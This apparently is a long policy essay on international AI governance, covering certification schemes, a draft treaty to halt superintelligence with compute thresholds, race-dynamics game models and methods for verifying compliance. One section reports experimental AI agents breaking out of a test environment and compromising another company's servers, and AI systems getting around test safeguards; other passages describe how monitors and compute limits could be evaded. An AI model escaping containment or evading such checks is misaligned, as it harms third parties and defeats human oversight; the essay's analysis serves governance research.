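To keep the pressure that comes from trade while giving more states a say, Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify states based on how well they regulate civilian AI. The organisation would assess national regulators, much as the FATF does, and leave those regulators to deal with companies. This would keep international inspectors away from developers' secrets, which could otherwise leak to competing states and spread the capabilities the scheme is meant to contain.

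Certified states would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell them chips and other inputs. A country that let its developers sell access to dangerous models without any checks would lose its certificate, and its exporters would lose customers in every certified country whose laws contained the ban. If certification itself required the ban, a certified country that kept buying would risk losing its own certificate. This would reverse the usual free-rider problem, because states would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

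The governing board would include states with and without leading AI industries, technical experts, and civil society. States with few regulators could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them. Trager and colleagues would accept starting with a smaller group if broad agreement took too long, though this would bring back some of the legitimacy problem.

The scheme depends on agreement about minimum standards, and it leaves out military AI. Stopping a shipment of chips at a border is also much easier than finding out whether a car company used an uncertified model to design its brakes. The threat of exclusion is weakest against the largest economies, because other countries would hurt themselves by cutting them off. Customs officers also can't check whether a group has downloaded an open-weight model, so certification would affect that group only if the standards had stopped the developer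 from publishing the model.

### Resilience as the alternative

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also take misuse seriously, would put most of the effort into resilience instead, which means making society better able to withstand attacks and recover from them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the main defences against misuse belong downstream of the model, where an attack would do its damage.

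They argue that a model may lack the context needed to detect misuse reliably. If a user asks for a persuasive email to a company's employees, the text could work equally well for marketing or for phishing, which tricks people into giving away passwords. The malicious part may be a link that the sender adds later, which is not in the request but which an email filter or browser can examine. A model that refused every request with a possible criminal use would be useless to almost everyone.

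Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that nonproliferation can last, because training a model of a given ability gets cheaper and more people learn how to do it. A regime would therefore have to control ever more actors in ever more countries. They warn that if it succeeded and only a few companies could supply capable models, much of society would depend on the same few systems, and one flaw could affect all of them. Better security for software and infrastructure would help against any attacker, whatever tools they used.

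The argument for resilience is most convincing for cyberattacks. Defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers exploit them, and a repair can reach millions of computers in days. The June suspension shows how denying access can hurt defenders, because the users who lost Mythos 5 were mostly people who protected other systems. But resilience has limits, because hospitals and water companies often run old software that nobody updates, and an attacker can do harm by breaching just one of them.

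Biological attacks are harder to withstand because a new pathogen could spread widely before anyone had developed a vaccine and given it to enough people. Preventing them is therefore worth much more. Some of the best preventive measures are outside the AI industry. Companies that make DNA to order can screen both the sequence and the customer. This is also a supplier control, but made-to-order DNA is a far more specialised product than chips, and a person who orders part of a dangerous virus has fewer possible innocent reasons than a person who rents a server. People who disagree about controlling chips can still agree on screening DNA orders.

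Hendrycks and colleagues accept that nonproliferation is not a permanent solution, but they expect it to give governments time to strengthen critical infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. So their disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is largely about how much time the controls can provide and what they would cost. If a dangerous capability becomes freely available two years after it first appears, supplier controls can protect people for at most those two years. Whether that is worth the expense depends on how much of the defensive work governments finish in the meantime.

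## Misalignment: shared safety research and evaluation, or a halt

Controls on suppliers and customers do little to stop a respectable company from training a dangerous system by accident. People who fear this tend to want either shared safety research or a halt, depending largely on how long they expect the research to take.

Suppose a company will build a superhuman system in five years, and researchers need eight years to learn how to make it safe. An international programme that doubled the pace of research would finish in four years, a year before the system is built. If the researchers need thirty years, the same programme would take fifteen and finish ten years too late, so only a delay would help. Experts disagree widely about which case is more realistic.

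### A shared laboratory

All states can use the results of safety research, so each is tempted to let the others pay for it. To address the resulting shortfall, Ho and colleagues propose an AI Safety Project modelled on CERN and on ITER, the international fusion experiment in France. It would have large amounts of computing power, its own engineers, and agreements with leading developers giving it access to their models. Its researchers would study how to detect dangerous abilities and unreliable behaviour, how to train systems to be more reliable, and how to monitor systems and respond to accidents after release.

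Ho and colleagues hope the project's reputation and resources would attract people who don't yet work on safety. Because perceptions of AI risk vary around the world, they expect the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to start the project and others to join later. The project would publish its safety findings. Members could own its commercially valuable inventions together or license them cheaply, which would give states another reason to join.

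The comparison with CERN is weakest on access. CERN's physicists use a collider that CERN owns, whereas safety researchers would need models that belong to companies. A visiting researcher could copy a model's weights, train an imitation on its answers, or find out how the company built it. Ho and colleagues think the project could reduce this risk by giving researchers only the access their work requires. Researchers who design tests can often work through a remote connection like the one customers use, while those who study a model's internal workings need the weights, though not necessarily those of the latest model. However, the latest models are the most likely to misbehave in new ways, and companies have the most reason to withhold them.

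A safety researcher who leaves a company for the project no longer sees how the newest systems are made, and the company loses someone who might have objected to a hasty release. Ho and colleagues suggest joint appointments, but leave open whether the project would be the best use of these researchers. These losses would matter less if most of the project's staff were new to the field.

### What rivals can share

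A laboratory that served only allies would leave out China, which has some of the leading developers. But the United States and China may not want to do safety research together if it helps the other side build better AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether joint research in each area would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information, or give one side a chance to harm the other. It concludes that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation.

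Some safety research clearly fails the first test. Researchers developed training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, partly to make AI systems follow human intentions, but it also made chatbots much more useful and helped create a large industry. A joint project on this method would have improved both countries' products. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities can fail the second test, because a good set of questions about biological weapons contains information that a weapons programme could use. A developer that knows the questions can also train its model to pass the evaluation.

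Verification research is easier to share because a method for proving what a chip has computed doesn't make any model more capable. Each side will also trust the method more if its own engineers helped design it, though they would still have to make sure the other side hadn't hidden a weakness in the equipment. Protocols, such as an agreed procedure for warning each other about an accident, reveal even less.

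Rivals can most safely share research on verification, which helps states keep promises about AI, and on protocols, which help them in an emergency. Neither addresses how to give a system safe aims, which is the research most needed by someone who fears misalignment. That research often requires work on capable models, which rivals are least willing to show each other.

Scientists have nonetheless agreed on some measures across this divide. In a 2024 statement, published in Noema as *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Chinese and Western scientists called for an international body to bring together national AI safety authorities. The body would ensure that states adopted a minimum set of precautions, including model registration and tripwires (warning signs that trigger an agreed response). It could later set standards for verifying that each state enforced its own rules.

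### Joint tests by national institutes

The nearest existing equivalent is a network of government institutes that test AI systems. Its members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The ten founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

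The institutes have run several joint tests. In one, they put harmful requests to models in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The models' safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and the institutes still needed people to check how an AI system had marked the answers. In 2025 they tested AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using software tools, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. They used this exercise mainly to learn how to run such tests, not to rank models.

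These exercises help institutes produce results that others can trust. A country whose officials speak Kiswahili can also find failures that a laboratory in California would miss. But a model that refuses harmful requests in every language could still have aims its developers did not intend, and none of these tests was designed to detect such aims.

The institutes also depend on companies and foreign governments for access to models. In October 2026 the US government lifted a block on American companies giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Even an ally with one of the best-known institutes can therefore lose access to the models it most wants to test if another government objects.

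### Two calls in autumn 2026

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and compromised servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Anthropic, Meta and Google later reported hacking incidents of their own, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. A group of governments and a group of scientists then called for new international bodies.

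On 21 September the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They cited recent cases of AI systems getting around the safeguards on tests. They want companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*). They ask governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask the members of the United Nations to explore an institution that would set standards, enable verification, and convene governments when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

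At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries supported the call (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). By the next day, leaders from 21 countries and the European Commission supported it (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The countries included Germany, Canada, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States, China, Britain or France. The call is not binding, and governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds.

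Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). IAEA inspectors have legal rights under agreements with the states they visit, and they can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment. AI inspectors would need similar rights in the United States and China, and an equally reliable way to measure the risk of dangerous behaviour. If those two countries did not join, the supporters could still refuse to admit untested models to their markets. That would give them some influence over American and Chinese companies that want to sell there, but none over what those companies do in their laboratories before release.

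The scientists published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) on 13 October. CNA reported around 400 signatories that day, and dpa-AFX gives a count of 463 from 34 countries. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. They make three recommendations:

- Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should adopt strong containment at once, and initially keep such models disconnected from the internet by default.
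- Governments and experts should help to establish an international body that standardises the best ways to align and contain models which do need outside access. The body should also record containment failures.
- Organisations must report security incidents that involve a containment failure to this body, which would eventually make them public.

The signatories accept that the incidents could show either that developers can't yet predict what their models will do, and so need better alignment, or that developers neglected ordinary security. They think both alignment research and better containment are necessary. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. CNA reports that he sees the incidents as mainly engineering failures, not evidence of a risk to human existence. Even if he is right, a register of such failures would be useful to engineers.

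Unlike most responses to misalignment, containment doesn't require anyone to know a model's aims. A model with no connection to the outside can't attack another company's servers, whatever its aims. But a model that books flights or repairs websites needs a connection, so somebody has to decide which actions to allow. The scientists would give that job to the international body.

Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist who signed the letter, compares sharing incident reports to aviation, where the whole industry learns from each accident. According to Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026), he adds that countries could cooperate on reporting without all adopting the same regulations. That makes the reporting body easier to agree on than a common licensing regime. But states would have to give the body the power to demand reports, and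 companies may be reluctant to publicise their failures.

Governments have shown interest in parts of this programme. Arab48 reports that in September Canada's AI minister talked to his G7 counterparts about a technology stability board that would assess models. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments, researchers and large AI companies pledged in Paris on 9 November to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings of serious incidents. The European Union's technology commissioner, however, told Reuters that existing EU law was enough to deal with rogue AI, according to CNA.

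All of these schemes rely on people surviving failures, noticing them, and correcting their methods, as engineers do when they redesign an aeroplane after a crash. People who favour a halt think the first serious failure of a superhuman system could leave nobody able to make such corrections.

### A draft treaty for a halt

The most detailed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide a draft treaty with a commentary on each article. They believe developers are not on track to solve alignment before they build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Under the treaty, states would prevent anyone from building superintelligence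 until researchers had solved alignment, which might take decades.

The United States and China would lead the coalition because a halt by either alone would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

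The two countries would be the first members of an executive council, which could add others. The council would act by consensus, and either country could veto decisions of a technical body that ran the system from day to day. In an emergency, the head of that body could tighten the limits for thirty days without waiting for the council. The main limits are these:

| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
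| Training a model | Above 10²² FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training a model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Keeping AI chips together | More than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s | Only in monitored facilities |

Developers have already passed the highest of these limits. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because better methods will produce more capable systems with the same computing power. There are precedents for caps below existing levels, such as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the leading naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships.

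To train a model in the range that needs approval, a developer would submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computing power it would need. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and give written approval before training began. They would check that the developer was using only methods from an approved list. The technical body could make exceptions for safety evaluations, medical technology, self-driving cars and other work it considered safe, and could let some of these projects exceed the upper limit.

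States would also prohibit research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Governments would keep track of them through intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers. Countries outside the agreement would face export controls on chips, then sanctions if they tried to build superintelligence. If necessary, members would disrupt their projects by other means.

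### What sixteen chips can do

The limits on training depend on the limit on chips, because inspectors can't approve or stop training they don't know about. So it is worth working out what somebody could do with the largest cluster exempt from monitoring.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so sixteen running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed would complete about 2 × 10²³ in a year. They would reach the 10²² threshold after about 18 days, the cap on further training of an existing model after six months, and the cap on new models after five years. Less precise arithmetic, which H100s can do about twice as fast, could roughly halve these times.

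The chip limit therefore does little to enforce the approval rule. A company with sixteen chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could complete an unapproved training run in under three weeks. Six months is also not very long for someone who wants to improve an existing open-weight model. The limit is much better at preventing very large runs. Training a new model with 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which the Biden administration began to control exports of weights, would take 500 years on sixteen chips.

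A violator could combine several clusters. Ten of them, with no loss of efficiency, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six months, using chips worth about $5 million. This would break the rules, because the draft counts chips networked to work together as one cluster, but inspectors would have to detect it. Scher and colleagues also limit each unmonitored cluster's memory and the speed of the connections between its machines, which would make distributed training less efficient.

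Better algorithms weaken the limit even if nobody breaks it. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. The following table assumes that trend continues and starts with a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train when the agreement begins. The last column gives the number of chips that would need five years to train an equally capable model.

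| Years after the start | FLOP needed for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s | Chip limit needed for the same protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 5 years | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 20 months | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 7 months | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 10 weeks | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 23 days | 0.2 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 8 days | 0.07 |

After three years, states would have to monitor every individual H100 to keep the original protection. After five, a developer could train a model of the same ability without passing even the lower threshold, so it would not need approval. Ordinary home computers would eventually become a concern too. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and consider it morally undesirable to try.

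Progress can also come in jumps, which give less warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar discovery would make sixteen chips as useful as about 115 were before. An approach other than deep learning might need far fewer chips than that.

For these reasons the treaty would probably fail without its restrictions on research. The restrictions should make progress slower than the table suggests, since much of it has come from laboratories that would have to stop this work. But research on algorithms is harder to detect than a data centre. A small group may also find it easier to do in secret if AI systems learn to do it themselves. Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before that happens.

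### What a halt would cost

Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would have major drawbacks. People would forgo benefits from more capable AI, companies and financial markets would lose money, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections could leak secrets. The plan has no political support from the governments it needs most, so Scher and colleagues also describe a staged version that begins with transparency and confidence-building.

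Much of the burden would fall on organisations that are nowhere near building superintelligence. A run of 10²² FLOP takes a single H100 about 7,000 hours. At a rental price of two or three dollars an hour, a company or university project costing around $20,000 would require inspectors from two governments. Exceptions could reduce the number of inspections, but officials would have to consider the requests. They would also decide which new methods to add to the approved list, and a useful technique might wait years because it could also help someone build a more general system.

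Tracking chips and researchers would give governments powers that they could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more likely to lead to tyranny, because a handful of people could end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. This is a good answer to people who expect superintelligence soon, but those who think it is distant or impossible would see the tracking as new surveillance now for protection that may never be needed.

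A halt could also slow some of the safety research it is meant to allow time for. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very advanced systems. Researchers couldn't observe these problems without building such systems, so they would have to rely on theory, weaker models, and any exceptions the technical body granted. Supporters of a halt can accept this because they think learning by building the systems is too dangerous. But the lack of direct observation makes it harder to say when researchers would have learned enough.

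Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for ending the halt, including years of success in the alignment field and an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. States with an interest in keeping or ending the restrictions would have reason to dispute whether researchers had met these conditions.

### Licensing, a joint project, or a later pause

Many people who take misalignment seriously would prefer that governments license advanced AI. SciTechDaily's *Leading AI scientists warn of unleashing risks beyond human control* describes one such programme. Developers, like companies in aviation, would have to make a safety case, a structured argument that their system can't cause serious harm. Strict requirements would apply automatically once AI reached certain capabilities, and would relax if progress slowed. Governments would be ready to license the development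 of exceptionally capable systems.

Supporters of licensing can object that a halt based on computing power treats safe and dangerous systems alike. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit what systems can do, but say that nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it. They also think that regulators know no better than developers how to align advanced AI. If they are right, an honest regulator would have to reject every safety case for a sufficiently powerful system, which would turn licensing into a halt, while a less careful regulator might approve one anyway.

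Their own plan doesn't avoid this problem entirely, because somebody would eventually have to judge whether it was safe to lift the ban. A licensing regulator would make similar judgements earlier and more often, under pressure from companies that had already spent a great deal on their systems. A halt puts the burden of proof on those who want to resume, which is an advantage if mistakes are irreversible but wasteful otherwise.

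Alternatively, states could build advanced AI in one joint project, which would let them avoid racing each other without giving up the technology's benefits. Ho and colleagues suggest that an international body with its own frontier models could give experts an early look at the problems other systems would soon cause, and could easily become a leading centre of safety research. Scher and colleagues object that the members of a joint project wouldn't know how to align superintelligence either. But they include a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, so the two groups disagree mainly about whether the safety research has to come first.

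Some AI companies hope that AI systems will do much of the alignment research, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt this, because early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem and more capable ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. They consider the approach too uncertain to risk everyone's lives on, though they do not claim that it must fail.

Other people want states to prepare for a pause without starting one. In July 2026, staff at AI companies signed a letter about slowing development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that many of the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause. He said they were worried about the direction of the technology and wanted the option to slow down later, with support from a third party.

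Scher and colleagues give two reasons not to wait. First, the number of chips keeps growing, which makes them harder to find. Second, once somebody has trained a system that can cause a catastrophe, preventing further training is not enough, because states also have to control how people use that system. Even states that want only the option to pause would need to know where the chips are, so both groups could support a register of chips now.

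## Races between states: verification and joint development

Two states that know AI is dangerous may still race because neither trusts the other to hold back. If researchers published a training method that made AI systems much more reliable but took three months longer, the United States and China might both skip it for fear of falling behind. Safety research and common standards could go unused until the rivalry eased.

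People who worry most about race dynamics therefore want to ease the rivalry first. Some would let each side check on the other, some would have the rivals build AI together, and others would rely on threats to sabotage any state that tried to pull ahead.

### A game between two states

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose whether to restrain their AI developers or let them race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

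| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a strict prisoner's dilemma, because A gets one point more by racing, whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if neither raced.

Suppose a monitor detects cheating with probability *q*. When it does, the other state starts racing too, and the cheater gets 1 instead of 4. Cheating on a state that restrains itself then yields 4(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 4 − 3*q*, on average. Restraint yields 3, so it is the better choice when *q* is above 1/3. A monitor can therefore deter cheating even if it misses most violations. The threshold depends heavily on how much a state gets by racing alone. If it got 10, because the winner could dominate the world, the monitor would have to catch about 78 per cent of violations.

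Even a good monitor doesn't help much if neither side expects the other to restrain itself at the start. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B restraining itself, and assume that A can start racing if the monitor catches B, so that A gets 1 rather than 0. Restraint is then A's better choice when *p* is at least (1 − *q*)/2*q*. If *q* is 1/3, A has to be certain that B will restrain itself. If *q* is 1/2, *p* has to be at least 1/2, and if *q* is 3/4, *p* has to be at least 1/6.

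If both governments think a hastily built system might be misaligned and escape control, winning the race is less attractive. Suppose the payoff from racing alone falls to 2, the other payoffs stay the same, and there is no monitor. A state will then prefer restraint if it expects its rival to hold back, since 3 is more than 2, but it will still race if it expects its rival to race. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 3*p* from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so restraint is better once *p* reaches 1/2.

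In this second game, a government that trusts the other side has no reason to cheat. Monitoring then serves to reassure each government that the other is holding back, and much weaker evidence may be enough for that. Open visits to data centres or regular talks between scientists could raise *p* from 40 to 60 per cent, even if they could not catch a determined cheat.

However, both governments have to hold the belief. If A fears misalignment and B doesn't, B still gets 4 for racing alone and will race whatever A does. A can work this out, so it will race too. A shared scientific assessment could change B's view of what racing is worth, but inspections of A's data centres would not.

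### When information makes a race more dangerous

Knowing more about a rival is not always an advantage. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

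A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety. They do this for three situations: no team knows any capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows everyone's. With *μ* at 1.5, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

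| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Complete ignorance is the safest situation in every row. When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader knows exactly how much safety it must give up to stay ahead. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.3, it sets its safety at 0.3 and accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster, because any more caution would make it worthwhile for the second team to overtake. A leader that knows it is far ahead can be more careful, but the added risk in close races outweighs this benefit.

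The pattern has exceptions. With less enmity, sharing all the information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability, as in the second and fourth rows. More teams usually mean more danger, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capabilities and differences in capability matter a lot. The winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks to catch up.

The model leaves out agreements, partial victories, and responses to a rival's moves. The information in it is also about a rival's capability, whereas a treaty monitor would report whether the rival was keeping its promises. The two can be hard to separate, since a register of chips would tell each side how many the other has, and so how close the race is. States might therefore do better to agree on limits before they publish such figures, or to use checks that reveal little beyond whether a state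 has complied.

### Methods of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies two tasks for verification, which are checking that states' declared computing is what they say it is and detecting undeclared computing on a large scale. The paper describes six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, devices that tap the connections between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The following table adds on-site inspections and methods for locating chips.

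| Method | What it could detect | What it could expose | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Large undeclared data centres | Their location and size | A way to find small or disguised ones |
| Register of chips | New chips that go astray | Purchases and total computing power | Records of many chips already sold |
| Security features in chips | Which model and code a chip ran | Models and code, if the security fails | Features that rival states would trust |
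| Network taps | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | Data passing between chips | Suitable taps and software to analyse the data |
| Power meters and other sensors | Computing that the declared work doesn't explain | Code and data, when inspectors rerun the work | Sensors and computers that both sides trust |
| On-site inspections | Extra equipment and tampering | Anything an inspector sees | Agreed rights of access |
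| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and false declarations | Unrelated secrets that staff know | Reliable protection from their own governments |
| National intelligence | Any of these | Whatever the spies find | Evidence that other states can check |

As with safeguards against misuse, several weak verification methods can be quite strong together, unless a cheat finds a weakness they share. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) assumes that governments might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification.

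### Finding hidden chips

States could track most new chips because few companies make them and their components. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If tracking failed, states could still stop production at a handful of factories. Chips already in use are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that around a million would remain unaccounted for.

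Investigators who can't find a chip through sales records can look for the data centre that houses it. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. In one researcher's test, software for finding data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. A data centre with 100 H100s is harder to spot because it fits in a 12-metre shipping container and its cooling units look like ordinary air conditioning.

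These figures apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. If a state disguises one, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a secret data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They also caution that the 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public information, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Whether this is good enough depends on what people fear. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed could break the cap on training in MIRI's draft treaty in about three days. That is a serious gap for someone who thinks a single dangerous system could end civilisation. It matters less to a government worried about falling behind, because the site would hold only about 0.05 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips, and a rival would need many more to win a race against companies with hundreds of thousands. An agreement to slow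 a race can therefore work with more hidden chips than a halt can, unless a breakthrough in algorithms lets a small data centre overtake the large ones.

### Checking what known chips are doing

Inspectors who have found a data centre still need to know what its chips are computing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software can recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But researchers achieved this in cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who disguises the work.

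Chips could also count their own operations. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop this feature, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it. He rates 20 such hardware methods and finds that those a treaty needs most are among the least mature. He also thinks the opportunity may not last, because chip production could spread to more companies and countries before the methods are ready.

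Rivals would have another reason to distrust a new feature in a chip. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) explain that nobody can check an advanced chip's entire structure without destroying it, so China could not be sure what an American chip was really reporting. They are more optimistic about separate devices attached to the network, because these don't need the most advanced manufacturing and the two sides could inspect them or make them together. With focused effort, simple versions might take only months to build and install.

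Such devices could be part of a scheme that checks a computation without revealing it:

1. As a data centre trains a model, the devices record cryptographic commitments, short strings that work like fingerprints of the code and data.
2. The state later takes the code and data to a neutral data centre, which both sides have built and both guard.
3. The fingerprints show whether these are the same files that it used in training.
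4. The neutral data centre runs the agreed tests and gives both sides only the results.

The state running the tests can keep them secret too, which avoids the risks of revealing them to a rival. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have already demonstrated this kind of mutually private exchange with existing technology.

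That technology relies on security features that chip companies designed for commercial customers. Harack thinks they are probably adequate for checking commercial models, but would not rely on them to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. One way to depend less on trusted chips is to monitor the data centre's connection to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method that records all the data going in and out of a cluster as raw evidence for later checks.

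Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not today verify compliance with rules about computing in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic: developers can spread training across many small data centres, algorithms improve quickly, and states use AI for secret work that a treaty also has to cover. They are much less hopeful about verifying detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons, because drones move around and an army is unlikely to let its enemy inspect their software.

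### Inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence

States could start using people to verify an agreement long before the hardware for it is ready. An inspector can walk through a data centre, count the racks and look for a cable that isn't on the plan. But she can also remember things she wasn't supposed to see. Harack and colleagues therefore advise against building military facilities next to AI data centres, since the military would have good reason to keep inspectors out. Software is easier to restrict in this respect, because both sides can examine it in advance to confirm that it will report only what they agreed.

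Whistleblowers can reveal what inspectors don't know to ask about. If each employee independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a secret project, the chance that somebody would report it would be about 87 per cent with 200 employees, but only 18 per cent with 20. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple enough to introduce now, but they are unsure how well these would work, because states that cheat can choose loyal staff. A government could also threaten employees' families. As AI systems take over more of the research, a secret project may need fewer people.

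People are especially important for verifying limits on research, because new algorithms can be developed without a large building. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible methods, including search warrants, reviews of training code, and ordinary intelligence gathering. Some are not ready, and Scher accepts that some may prove undesirable. A free society might reject a treaty that required its scientists to tell foreign officials what they had been working on.

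Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's permission. But a government that learns of a violation from a spy may be unable to show other states the evidence without exposing the spy, and those states would then have trouble telling its accusation from a false one. The United States ran into this problem before the Iraq war, when it presented intelligence about weapons that turned out not to exist. Inspectors with a legal right to visit suspicious sites would give other states better evidence.

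### Building advanced AI together

Joint development would make the race less attractive by giving rivals a share in the same system. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, merging teams helps because it usually reduces both the number of competitors and the enmity between them. With *μ* at 1.5 and all capabilities public, going from five teams with enmity of 1 to two teams with enmity of 0.5 would cut the risk of disaster from 75 to 30 per cent.

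CERN is the usual model for joint development. Twelve European states founded it in 1954, and its member states pay according to their national income and have one vote each on its council. Physicists publish their results, so no member gains much by getting them first. A CERN for AI would have to share something with far greater commercial and military value. Its members might agree to publish safety methods but keep the AI model's weights in one place and give each member access.

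Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, had a structure that the leading state found easier to accept. Members held shares and votes roughly in proportion to their investment. The American company Comsat managed the system and at first held more than half of the shares. Other countries accepted this unequal arrangement because they got satellite services sooner and more cheaply than they could have alone. An AI project with this structure could give the United States a large share at the start and reduce it as other members invested more.

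The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. A joint AI project among allies might likewise leave China and its partners in a rival bloc. In the Armstrong model, if all capabilities were public, merging five moderately hostile teams (enmity of 0.5) into two very hostile ones (enmity of 1) would reduce the risk only from 54 to 52 per cent, because the greater hostility would offset almost all the benefit of having fewer competitors.

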